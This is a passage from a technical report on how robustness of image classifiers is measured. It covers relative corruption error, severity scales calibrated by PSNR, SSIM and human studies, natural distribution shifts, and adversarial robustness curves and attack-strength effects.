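relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy under damage) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without images).

A score of 0% means the corruption does no harm, and 100% means the corrupted image is as useless as no image. Using accuracy without the image as the floor is better than using chance accuracy, because models can often beat chance from the text alone.

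However, relative corruption error becomes unstable when a model gains little from seeing the images. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from the images in MMMU-Pro, and it lost 7.4 points under both heavy upsampling and heavy elastic stretching. Its relative corruption error is therefore 104% in both settings, and the study calls these corruptions truly adversarial because they appear to make an image worse than no image. But with 324 scored questions, 7.1 points is 23 questions and 7.4 points is 24, so the finding depends on a difference of one question.

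The benefit is also an estimate. If removing the images changed a fifth of the model's answers, the standard error of the 7.1-point gain would be about 2.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2 to 12 points. Even if the 7.4-point loss were exact, the relative corruption error could be from about 60% to more than 300%. The study limited the problem by checking that every benefit was above 7 points, but that threshold is too low for so few questions.

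The choice of score also changes which models look robust, as it did with AlexNet and ResNet-50. Mean corruption error mainly rewards accuracy, while relative corruption error favors models with little accuracy to lose. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B has the best average relative corruption error at −6.8%, so it did slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones. Its mean corruption error is 98.9, close to the 100 of the reference model, which had the lowest clean accuracy of the nine models. InternVL3.5-8B is among the best three by mean corruption error, at 89.1, but second worst by relative corruption error, at 16.5%.

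### Fewer changed answers in a model cascade

Hendrycks and Dietterich created a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, with sequences of more than 30 slightly different versions of each photograph. Testers count how often a classifier's answer changes from one frame to the next. Counting changes avoids having to choose what to divide by, but it can also make a failing system look robust.

*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) used similar sequences to test a cascade of two classifiers that saves energy. A small classifier labels each image first, and the cascade passes the image to a larger classifier only if the small one's confidence is below 70%. On clean images in ten categories, the cascade was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the large classifier alone.

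As the images gradually deteriorated, the cascade's accuracy fell to between 80% and 85%, depending on the type of damage. But its answers changed 67% less often from frame to frame under simulated weather and 9% less often under noise. In a harder test with 100 categories, accuracy fell from 74.4% to between 51% and 59%, and answers again changed less often.

The share of images the cascade passed to the large classifier fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39% in the first test, and from 78.7% to about 60% in the second. The small classifier handled more of the images as they got harder, and it gave steadier answers that were more often wrong. A tester who looked only at changed answers would have concluded that corruption made the cascade more stable.

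The size of the reduction in changed answers is hard to interpret, because a sequence of identical clean frames would produce no changes and Mitra and colleagues don't explain what baseline they used. The falls in accuracy and in the share of images passed on don't depend on that baseline. Mitra and colleagues recommend measuring all three together, since an engineer can use a drop in the share of images passed on to detect trouble even when nobody knows the correct answers.

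## Checking severity scales against people and natural images

Test designers choose what "level 3" means, so a sharp drop at level 3 may come from their scale rather than from the model. Testers can check this by showing people the same kinds of damaged images, measuring how much each image differs from the original, or seeing whether results on damaged images carry over to unaltered photographs.

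### People and networks under the same damage

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested people and three image classifiers on photographs with reduced contrast or added noise. Each person saw a photograph for 0.2 seconds, then a noise pattern, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog or bottle. The viewing time was short because the networks process an image in a single pass, while people who look for longer can use feedback within the brain. The contrast and noise experiments each had eight levels and five participants, and the whole study collected 39,680 judgements.

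In the noise experiment, the width sets the range of the random values added to each pixel. The last two columns give the widths at which accuracy fell to roughly 46% and 17%.

| | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy at width 0.1 (%) | Width for about 46% | Width for about 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
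| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

It takes 1.7 times as much noise to lower people's accuracy from 46% to 17%, and 1.7 to 1.9 times as much to lower the networks' accuracy over a similar range. In proportional terms, the networks fail about as gradually as people do over that part of the curve. But they start failing much earlier, since people tolerate 3.5 to 6 times as much noise before their accuracy drops to 46%. This is why, on a plot against noise width, the networks seem to collapse while people barely notice the noise. The ratios are rough because the accuracies match only to within five points, but the experiment is still better evidence that these networks fail early than that they fail abruptly.

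People scored over 90% on full-contrast photographs but only 80.5% on the images "without noise". In the follow-up study described below, the noise images were first turned grey and cut to 30% contrast, so even level 0 was a degraded image. This probably explains the lower score.

At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" 92% of the time and GoogLeNet 86% of the time, whatever the photograph showed, while people spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories. Counting only how often answers changed from one noisy level to the next would have made these two networks look very stable.

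Noise was especially hard for networks. When contrast fell, VGG-16 did about as well as people, and at 1% contrast it still got 17.5% right, while people were guessing.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of damage and 82,880 judgements. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better with every other kind of damage, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, rotation and noise.

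They then trained new networks on damaged images. A network trained on a single kind of damage beat people on that kind by a wide margin. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) scored close to chance on uniform noise, though the two look similar to people. Training on eight kinds at once gave high accuracy on all eight, but only 11% to 14% on a kind of noise left out of training. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

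These networks are now very old, so the size of their gap to people is weak evidence about current models. The result about training matters more for severity scales, because two kinds of damage that people find equally hard and can barely tell apart may be completely different tests for a network.

### Measuring visible change on a continuous scale

The same setting can affect two photographs very differently. Brightening a dark photograph may make the object easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount may erase it. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measure the damage in each image instead of relying on the setting that produced it. They use visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives.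 Visible change is then

Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF),

which runs from 0 for an untouched image to 1 when nothing visible is left.

Their method has four steps:

1. Pick photographs and damage each one at a strength drawn at random from the whole range.
2. Measure Δv for each damaged image and group images with the same value.
3. Work out accuracy in each group and fit a smooth curve that can never rise.
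4. Take the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy over all amounts of visible change.

If h(v) is the fitted curve for people and m(v) the curve for a model, the two scores that compare them are

HMRI = 1 − ∫ max(0, h(v) − m(v)) dv / ∫ h(v) dv

MRSI = ∫ max(0, m(v) − h(v)) dv / ∫ m(v) dv.

The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index is 1 if the model never performs worse than people. The Model Robustness Superiority Index is above 0 if the model outperforms people anywhere on the scale. Because the scores are separate, better performance at one end of the scale can't cancel worse performance at the other.

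Suppose people are 90% accurate when Δv is below 0.8 and 40% accurate above that. A model that is 80% accurate below 0.8 and 60% accurate above it has an HMRI of 0.90 and an MRSI of 0.05. A second model matches people until Δv reaches 0.64, where its accuracy suddenly drops to 40% and stays there. Its HMRI is also 0.90, so the sudden drop can't be detected from this score, and other area-based scores have the same limitation.

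Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 judgements of damaged images and 50,000 of originals from 7,718 people recruited online. They compared these people with 21 models on 14 kinds of damage. They also checked how much of the Δv scale ImageNet-C's five fixed levels cover, by dividing the scale into 40 bins and counting the bins with at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered from 33% of the scale (for motion blur and glass blur) to 59% (for brightness), while random sampling covered 59% to 100%.

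The gaps affected the classifiers' rankings. ImageNet-C has almost no Gaussian-noise images with Δv below 0.5, so its score for noise mostly reflects heavy damage. Two versions of one classifier, NoisyMix, had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's noisy images but different accuracies over the full range of Δv, and two other classifiers swapped ranks.

No model matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gaps were largest under blur. Under Gaussian noise, the best three models were more accurate than people only when Δv was above 0.85, where little of the picture is left.

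The fitted curves are more informative than the scores. Under uniform noise, the larger of two versions of the DeiT classifier was closer to people until Δv reached about 0.8, when its accuracy dropped rapidly to well below the smaller version's. The larger version had the better HMRI, so someone who chose by that score would have picked the model with the sharper drop.

People's accuracy also declined unevenly, falling slowly at first and then much faster after a turning point for all 14 kinds of damage. A model that matched people exactly would therefore not degrade gradually on this scale. The turning point could come partly from how VIF spaces the images. The curves also average over many people, so they don't show how abruptly any one person fails.

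The method has other limits. The fitted curve can't rise, so it removes real reversals along with random ones. VIF works only for changes to pixels, not for rotation or other changes of shape. And a better score may only reflect training on the kinds of damage used in the test. When Shen and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images with those kinds of damage, its HMRI for glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77. They see this as a step towards human robustness, but the experiments from 2018 show that such training can do little for damage the network hasn't seen.

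Human data are expensive, so Shen and colleagues looked for ways to reuse them. People's curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were their curves for five kinds of blur, so each group could share one set of human results. The models still need separate tests, because most did better under uniform noise than Gaussian noise.

### Calibrating levels by image similarity

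Testers can also set levels without any human data, by comparing each damaged image with its original. The most common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE),

where M is the highest possible pixel value and MSE is the average squared difference between the two images' pixels. It is in decibels, and a fall of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, and it equals 1 when the images are identical.

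*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, the 2026 study whose bird classifier appeared earlier, used both measures to set levels for six kinds of sensor fault, such as dead pixels and missing scan lines. Before running any model, the researchers measured 500 images from each dataset at every level. They required the damage to increase with each level. To roughly match ImageNet-C, they aimed for about 25 dB at level 1, and about 12 to 14 dB with an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at level 5.

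Fixing the levels in advance is good practice because nobody can adjust them later to produce a smoother curve. But each kind of damage has only one strength setting, so the levels can't be matched on two image-quality measures at once. At level 5 on ImageNet photographs, PSNR was between 11.4 and 12.8 dB for all six sensor faults, while SSIM ranged from 0.14 to 0.67.

According to the study, equal levels are not equally hard across types. Its results for one model, which scores 70% on clean ImageNet photographs, show how large the differences are. Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog come directly from ImageNet-C.

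| Damage at level 5 | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked patch | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47 |
| Fog | 12.2 | 0.47 | 28 |
| JPEG compression | 24.7 | 0.71 | 24 |
| Random dead pixels | 12.8 | 0.30 | 23 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5 |

PSNR rates a masked patch as more damaging than Gaussian noise, but the model gets nine times as many images right with the patch as with the noise. SSIM rates the noise as more damaging, which matches the model's results. Both measures rank JPEG compression as the mildest of the five corruptions. However, it lowers the model's accuracy about as much as dead pixels do, even though dead pixels cause roughly 15 times the squared error.

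Difficulty also depends on the task, which a measure computed only from pixels cannot account for. Masking 30% of the picture lowered the model's accuracy on ImageNet from 70% to 47%, but it lowered the accuracy of the corresponding bird-species model from 76% to 16%. People can often recognise a dog from the visible part of a photograph, but telling two similar birds apart may depend on a detail behind the mask.

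### The same level in different software

The same severity level can mean different amounts of damage in different software, even when the operation has the same name. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from three collections of image-degrading software on 5,000 photographs. Two of the collections include an operation called "Gaussian blur", with these PSNR values in decibels.

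| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C style | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| ARNIQA (made for research on image quality) | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |

Level 3 in the second collection is about as strong as level 1 in the first. Level 1 in the second collection has no measurable effect, since its value of 50 dB is the one recorded for an unchanged image. A model that starts to fail at 24 dB would seem to fail at level 2 in the first collection and at level 4 in the second.

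On some scales, a higher severity level doesn't always mean a larger change to the image. In the ImageNet-C style collection, levels 1 and 2 of elastic stretching change the image more than levels 3 to 5 do, as measured by PSNR, SSIM and a third measure, LPIPS, which compares images by a neural network's internal response to them. If a model did better at level 3 than at level 2, the scale would probably be the reason. Stretching also moves objects, but the object positions used to score detection aren't updated to match, so part of any measured loss comes from the scoring.

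Measuring the levels can also reveal software faults. Five of the 24 operations in the ARNIQA collection measure 50 dB at every level. If a model's performance doesn't drop under these operations, that isn't evidence of robustness, because the images may not have changed. JPEG compression at its mildest level measures 4.9 dB in the ARNIQA collection and 28.1 dB in the other collection. The ARNIQA value looks more like a bug than mild compression.

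Becker and colleagues also observe that detectors can stay fairly stable over all five levels and then degrade sharply under stronger damage, so a flat curve up to level 5 doesn't rule out a sharp drop just beyond it. They suggest extending the scale in equal steps of measured damage, though existing software often has no stronger setting.

### Choosing what to anchor a scale to

Physical units, such as the width of the noise distribution or the time a shutter stays open, are the easiest to reproduce and the most useful to an engineer, who can compare them with the conditions a camera will operate in. They don't allow comparisons between types of distortion, because 10 degrees of rotation has no equivalent in pixels of blur.

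PSNR and SSIM each score every type of damage on a common scale and take almost no compute. They are good for checking that levels are in order, that two programs agree, and that the damage happened at all. They are poor at predicting difficulty, as the masked patches and JPEG images show, so Becker and colleagues are right to offer them only as descriptions of the damage.

Unlike the other two, human performance shows whether the correct answer is still visible. If people get only 10% of level-5 images right, a model's failure on those images isn't a weakness worth fixing. But human accuracy depends on who the people are and how long they look, and it doesn't show which kinds of damage affect a model in similar ways.

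A sensible approach is to plot accuracy against physical strength, give a similarity measure for each level, and test people at a few levels to find where the task becomes impossible. These steps don't settle whether a decline is really abrupt, because stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis changes how steep a curve looks, as the earlier example with two testers showed, and no single axis is correct. Changing the scale does not change the order of the results, however. If one model is more accurate than another on the same images, it remains so whatever the tester calls the level.

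### Separating robustness from accuracy on natural images

A severity scale is artificial even when it is well calibrated. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether models that cope well with artificial damage also cope well with ordinary photographs that differ from their training data. They ran 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions. One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test.

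More accurate models usually do better on any new test, so Taori and colleagues had to separate robustness from plain accuracy. They took 78 ordinary models and plotted accuracy on the new photographs against accuracy on the original ones. After rescaling both axes with the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), the points lay close to a straight line. The line gives β(x), the accuracy to expect on the new test from a model that scores x on the original. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that expectation:

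ρ = (accuracy on the new test) − β(accuracy on the original test).

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on the new one, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The first loses less, but the second is more accurate on both tests. Suppose, using invented expected scores, that ordinary models with 80% on the original test usually score 68% on the new one, and that those with 90% usually score 80%. The first model's effective robustness is then 75 − 68 = +7 points, and the second's is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

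This corrects for clean accuracy better than subtracting or dividing by it, because it uses the relationship models actually follow instead of assuming one. However, it needs a large, suitable set of ordinary models, and a different set could change the line.

A model can also be a bad choice despite high effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ, the change in accuracy on the new test when a training method is applied to a given model. In a test with video frames, models trained to resist attacks exceeded their expected accuracy by 6.7 points on average. But the ResNet-50 models among them scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50. The training had lowered accuracy so much that exceeding the expected accuracy didn't make up for it.

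Robustness to artificial damage hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for attacks. Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural tests, but the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

The correlations may be low partly because there was so little variation to predict. On ImageNetV2, accuracy on the original test explained almost all the variation between ordinary models, and one of the clearest exceptions among the accurate models was only 2.1 points above the fitted line. Random error can easily hide a relationship between differences that small. Taori and colleagues also say that their result concerns averages over many corruptions, and that some single types, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted the natural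 results better.

ImageNet-A, a test set of natural photographs, shows how choosing the images can create a sudden jump in scores. It consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The slope changes at ResNet-50's accuracy because the designers used that model to choose the photographs.

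### The case that artificial tests do carry over

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disputed the conclusion with new test sets in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). One of them, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. The table gives error rates for several versions of ResNet. DeepAugment and AugMix are methods of training a model on artificially altered images.

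| | Error on ordinary photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50 trained against attacks | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |

Training on altered images cut the error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points and left the error on ordinary photographs unchanged, so higher clean accuracy can't explain the gain. The model trained against attacks has the smallest drop but the highest error, which is another reason not to rank models by drop size.

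Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, and found that results on artificial blur tracked results on these. This is the most relevant evidence on either side of this report's question, because both tests involve the same kind of damage. However, the set is small and the photographs have no severity levels.

Their third test used photographs of shop fronts and changed one thing at a time. Changing the year or camera had little effect on the error rate. Moving from North America to France roughly doubled it, and none of the training methods helped much.

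The two groups disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Taori and colleagues later analysed ImageNet-R and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the same combination of DeepAugment and AugMix. Training on artificially altered images seems to help when the natural change affects texture or sharpness, as in paintings and blurry photographs. It helps little when the content changes, as in photographs of French shops. Results on artificial blur are therefore reasonable evidence of how a model will handle real blur, but weak evidence of how it will handle photographs from an unfamiliar country.

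### Subgroups within a natural test

A single accuracy score on natural images can hide differences between groups of images, just as an average over kinds of damage can hide differences between those kinds. For example, two hypothetical models might be tested on a set of photographs in which 90% are typical and 10% show animals in unusual places.

| | Original test (%) | Typical photographs (%) | Unusual places (%) | Whole new test (%) |
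|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 40 | 67 |
| Model B | 90 | 82 | 25 | 76 |

On the whole test, the model with the higher original accuracy is also more accurate on new photographs. It is less accurate on animals in unusual places, perhaps because model B relies more on the background. A trend line fitted to the last column would not show this reversal.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new images without knowing the right answers. These methods failed on datasets whose groups involve a strong spurious correlation, a misleading link such as that between cows and grass. To find out whether the grouping itself caused the failures, the researchers split another dataset by category, which creates groups without such links. Five methods then ranked models fairly well in every category, with average rank correlations between predicted and true performance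 of 0.64 to 0.79. The misleading links therefore seem to matter more than the division into groups, and engineers who want to detect a decline without knowing the right answers should check for them first.

### The missing dose

Researchers can use natural photographs to test whether a ranking of models holds up outside the laboratory, but they can't plot a degradation curve from them because they don't control how severe the change is in each image. A photograph taken in fog usually has no matching photograph taken in clear weather. Without one, researchers can't compare a model's answers on the clean and foggy images, find the model's breaking point or calculate PSNR.

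As fog thickens, drivers turn on their headlights, fewer people are out walking and the photographer may stand closer to the subject. If accuracy is 20 points lower in dense fog than in light fog, part of the difference could come from these other changes. The shop-front test avoids some of this by changing one attribute at a time, but countries such as France and Mexico can't be ranked by severity. Video frames come closer to matched pairs because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, but the amount of change between them isn't controlled.

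A tester who wants real optical blur at controlled levels could photograph the same objects repeatedly while turning the lens out of focus by measured amounts. This would give a true curve of model performance against defocus for that camera, but it would cover far fewer scenes than a collection of web photographs.

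## Experiments with worst-case attacks

In an attack, the tester sets an exact limit on the size of the change, whereas nobody can measure how severe the change is in a natural photograph. A robustness curve plots worst-case accuracy, A(ε), against this size limit, ε. A(ε) is the share of inputs whose breaking points are larger than ε. An input the model gets wrong before any change has a breaking point of zero.

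Suppose a model classifies nine of ten photographs correctly, and those nine have breaking points at attack sizes 1 through 9. Its accuracy starts at 90% and falls by 10 percentage points with each unit of attack size. If all nine breaking points were 5 instead, accuracy would stay at 90% below size 5 and then drop to zero. True worst-case accuracy can't rise as attack size grows, and it can fall below chance to zero because the adversary searches for wrong answers.

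Attack sizes for images often appear as fractions such as 8/255. Each colour value in a pixel runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the adversary change every value by up to 8.

### Curves that cross

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed replacing accuracy at a single size limit with these curves. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed how misleading a single limit can be. They attacked small image classifiers with the same design but different training, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table shows some of their error rates converted to accuracies (%).

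| Size limit | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Training on attacked images | 62 | 32 | 8 |
| Training with a robust loss | 57 | 43 | 27 |

A robust loss penalises a calculated bound on the model's worst possible error. Compared with training on attacked images, it scores 5 points lower at the smallest attack limit and 19 points higher at the largest, so its performance starts lower but declines more gradually. All three limits are within the range researchers normally use for these photographs, so a researcher could honestly report either method as better, depending on the limit tested.

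Testing a few more limits helps, but it can't rule out further crossings. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of limits with no limits in common, there are two classifiers and a set of data for which the first classifier does better at every limit on one list and the second does better at every limit on the other. Their construction puts the two classifiers' boundaries far apart on a line, so that each classifier fails first on a different group of points. They can then place each group at any distances they choose. Real data are unlikely to be arranged this way, but the proof shows that the better classifier at the tested limits may not be better between them.

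Many researchers tested only one limit. Risse and colleagues found that, of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single limit, five for a few limits and five for an extensive range. Public leaderboards have the same problem. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 when the limit applies to each colour value separately.

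Testing at a single attack limit makes a model look especially robust when that limit matches the one used in training. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks to recognise clothing in Fashion-MNIST images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. One network trained on attacks of size 0.1 had an accuracy of 86.0% on clean images, 73.0% at size 0.1 and only 8.4% at size 0.2. The second step accounts for 83% of the total drop in accuracy, which makes it a cliff, though three measurements are too few to locate the cliff between 0.1 and 0.2. A network trained at size 0.2 fell only from 75.3% at size 0.1 to 68.2% at size 0.2.

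Risse and colleagues saw a milder version in two of their curves, which changed slope at about the training size. They suggest that training may push the breaking points just past the size it targets, which gives a good score at that size without making the model much more robust beyond it.

### The choice of distance measure

The size of a change to an image can mean the largest change to any one value (ℓ∞), the straight-line distance between the original and changed images (ℓ2), the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) or the number of values changed (ℓ0).

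For a linear classifier, which separates two categories with a straight line or flat surface, switching between the first three measures multiplies every breaking point by the same constant. This stretches or squeezes the curve without otherwise changing its shape. But the constant differs between classifiers, so two classifiers' curves can cross under one measure and not under another.

When the decision boundary is curved, the choice of distance measure can also change the shape of the accuracy curve. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at a straight-line distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary. When attack size is measured by straight-line distance, accuracy falls from 100% to zero in a single jump at size 1. Under the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ measures, the same points lie at various distances from the boundary, so the same classifier's accuracy falls in several steps. This is a constructed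 two-dimensional example, and it doesn't show how often the problem arises in real networks.

The data also limit how large an attack is worth testing. Using the ℓ∞ measure on a scale from 0 to 1, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two images from different categories were 0.88 apart for handwritten digits but only 0.07 apart for German traffic signs. A limit of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits but would let an adversary turn some signs into others. Even 0.035 is too much for the closest pair of signs, because the adversary can move both images to the midpoint, where any single answer is wrong for one of them. Some of the performance drop under large attacks can therefore come from the images themselves, and no training method could prevent it.

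### Area scores

An area score averages accuracy over a range of sizes, so the result doesn't depend on a single limit. If the range extends until accuracy reaches zero, the area under a robustness curve equals the average breaking point. In the ten-photograph example, the average is 4.5 both for the model that declines evenly and for the one that collapses at size 5. A tester could distinguish them by the spread of their breaking points, reported as the sizes by which a quarter, half and three-quarters of the inputs have failed.

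Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, count only the area above chance and set no upper limit on size. If accuracy falls smoothly from A to chance N at size S, the score is roughly

½ × S × (A − N).

One of their networks had a clean accuracy of 68.4% and fell to the 10% chance level at a size of about 0.07. The formula gives 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0197. A network that stayed at 68.4% up to size 0.035 and then dropped straight to chance would also score 0.0204.

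Other scores only count attacks up to a chosen size, and that choice can reverse a ranking. In *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) compared versions of their defence that differed in one training setting, σ. They averaged accuracy up to 16/255, beyond which they judged that people would notice the change, and again up to 30/255, beyond which they judged that people would no longer recognise the object.

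| Average accuracy (%) | σ = 100 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes 0 to 16/255 | 44.4 | 39.9 |
| Sizes 0 to 30/255 | 27.1 | 28.2 |
| Sizes 16/255 to 30/255 (calculated from the other two rows) | 7 | 15 |

The second version scores higher over the wider range only because it averages 15% accuracy on heavily altered images, where the first averages 7%. Guessing among ten categories would get about 10%, so neither version is much use on those images. I would choose the first version unless I expected attacks that change images in ways people could see.

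In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) compare models that start from different accuracies by dividing each model's average accuracy over a range of attack sizes by its accuracy at the start of the range. A model that loses no accuracy scores 1. They trained 20 copies of LeNet, a small network, on handwritten digits and 20 on CIFAR-10 photographs, then attacked them at sizes from 0 to 0.3. The digit models scored 0.52 on average and the photograph models 0.10.

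This adjustment removes the advantage that an accurate model would otherwise have, but it has the usual weakness of relative scores. A classifier that gives the same answer to every image is right 10% of the time with or without an attack, so it gets a perfect score of 1. Kunhardt and colleagues also point out that the comparison needs equal chance levels, which they had because both datasets have ten categories. The upper limit of the range matters here too. If accuracy falls in a straight line to zero at size 0.05, the score is 0.5 when the range ends there and 0.08 when it ends at 0.3.

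Expected viable performance, the score that McCoppin and colleagues propose, ignores accuracy that is too low to be useful. If τ is the minimum acceptable accuracy and D is the size at which accuracy first falls below it, then

EVP = ∫₀ᴰ A(ε) dε.

They start from the model's average performance across attack sizes, treating every size up to some maximum as equally likely and counting performance below τ as zero. Sizes beyond D then contribute nothing, so changing the maximum rescales the scores without changing the ranking, as long as the maximum is at least as large as every model's D. With τ at 70%, a model trained on attacks of size 0.5 scored higher than models trained on larger ones. Training on larger attacks had improved accuracy mostly where it was below 70%, and had lowered it somewhat where it was above 70%. A score that counted all accuracy above chance would have ranked the models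 trained on larger attacks higher.

The ranking now depends on the minimum accuracy, τ, instead of the upper limit on attack size, as the earlier comparison of four classifiers showed. The minimum is easier to choose well, because an engineer is more likely to know what accuracy a job needs than what size of attack to expect. But it also introduces an abrupt cutoff. With τ at 70%, a model that holds 71% accuracy over a long range of attack sizes gets credit for the whole range, while one that holds 69% gets none. The suggested default is also very low when there are many categories. It is 1.7% for 1,000 categories, and a model with that accuracy is hardly viable.

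All these scores average over attack sizes as if the sizes were random, but an adversary who can choose the size will usually pick the largest change likely to go unnoticed. Averaging makes more sense as a way to handle uncertainty about where that limit is.

### How a weak attack distorts the curve

Calculating true worst-case accuracy is impractical for most networks, as Croce and colleagues explain, so testers search for harmful changes instead. A typical attack finds the small change that would most increase the model's error, makes it and repeats. Because the search can miss harmful changes, the measured accuracy curve is an upper bound on the true one. Certification methods provide a lower bound by proving that no change up to some size can make the model's output wrong, but that bound is often far below the true accuracy.

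An upper bound on accuracy doesn't limit how steep the true curve can be. Suppose the smallest change that makes the model fail is of size 2 for every photograph, but a poor search finds changes of size 2 for some photographs, 5 for others and 9 for the rest. The true curve drops to zero at 2, but the measured curve declines gradually between 2 and 9 only because the search performed unevenly.

Sometimes a curve's shape shows that the attack was too weak. Kunhardt and colleagues used a single-step attack, and some of their curves for photographs rise again at large attack sizes, which is impossible under an ideal attack. They chose it because it took little computation and fooled the models well enough. Their scores are still upper bounds, and a stronger attack could lower the 0.52 for handwritten digits considerably. For instance, a 20-step attack of size 0.1 made Durgule's ordinarily trained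 clothing classifier get all 10,000 test images wrong.

More often, the curve shows no sign that the attack was too weak. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with a fixed limit on perturbation size, first using 10 steps and then 200. ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points from the extra steps. Across all 42 networks, the share of correct answers kept after 10 steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the further loss by 200 steps, so it did not predict which networks would collapse.

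A different measurement from the short attack did predict the later loss. Huang and colleagues recorded how far a single step reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the highest-scoring wrong one, and how much further the 10-step attack reduced it. They divided the extra reduction by the largest drop that the model's gradient predicted. This ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss, presumably because an attack that is still making good progress can do more damage if it continues.

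Seventeen networks lost at least 20 points between the short attack and the long one. They included all 11 networks with the highest values of this measure, but only five of the 11 that a tester would pick by survival rate, which is about as many as random choice would find. Picking networks by this measure could save a lot of computing, since the long attacks took 41 GPU-hours and the short ones took two.

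Four networks that other researchers had trained to resist attacks lost no accuracy when the number of attack steps rose from 10 to 200. This result covers only four networks and one small limit on perturbation size, but it suggests that weak attacks are most misleading on models without such training.

### Ensembles of minimum-size attacks

Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image can give a tighter bound. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do this with attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model, instead of testing whether any change within a fixed limit does. Each result estimates that image's breaking point, so one set of runs produces the whole curve.

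Some attacks stop improving early, and different attacks succeed on different images. Scionis and colleagues therefore built their ensembles step by step, each time giving more queries (forward or backward passes through the model) to whichever attack brought the largest improvement per query. They made versions that use up to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. They used 17 defended models to choose the mix of attacks and tested it on 13 others.

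The baseline was AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboards. The table gives the number of test models, out of 13, on which the 12,000-query ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack.

| Distance measure | Over the whole curve | At AutoAttack's usual size limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total change (ℓ1) | 13 | 10 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2) | 12 | 13 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 10 | 5 |

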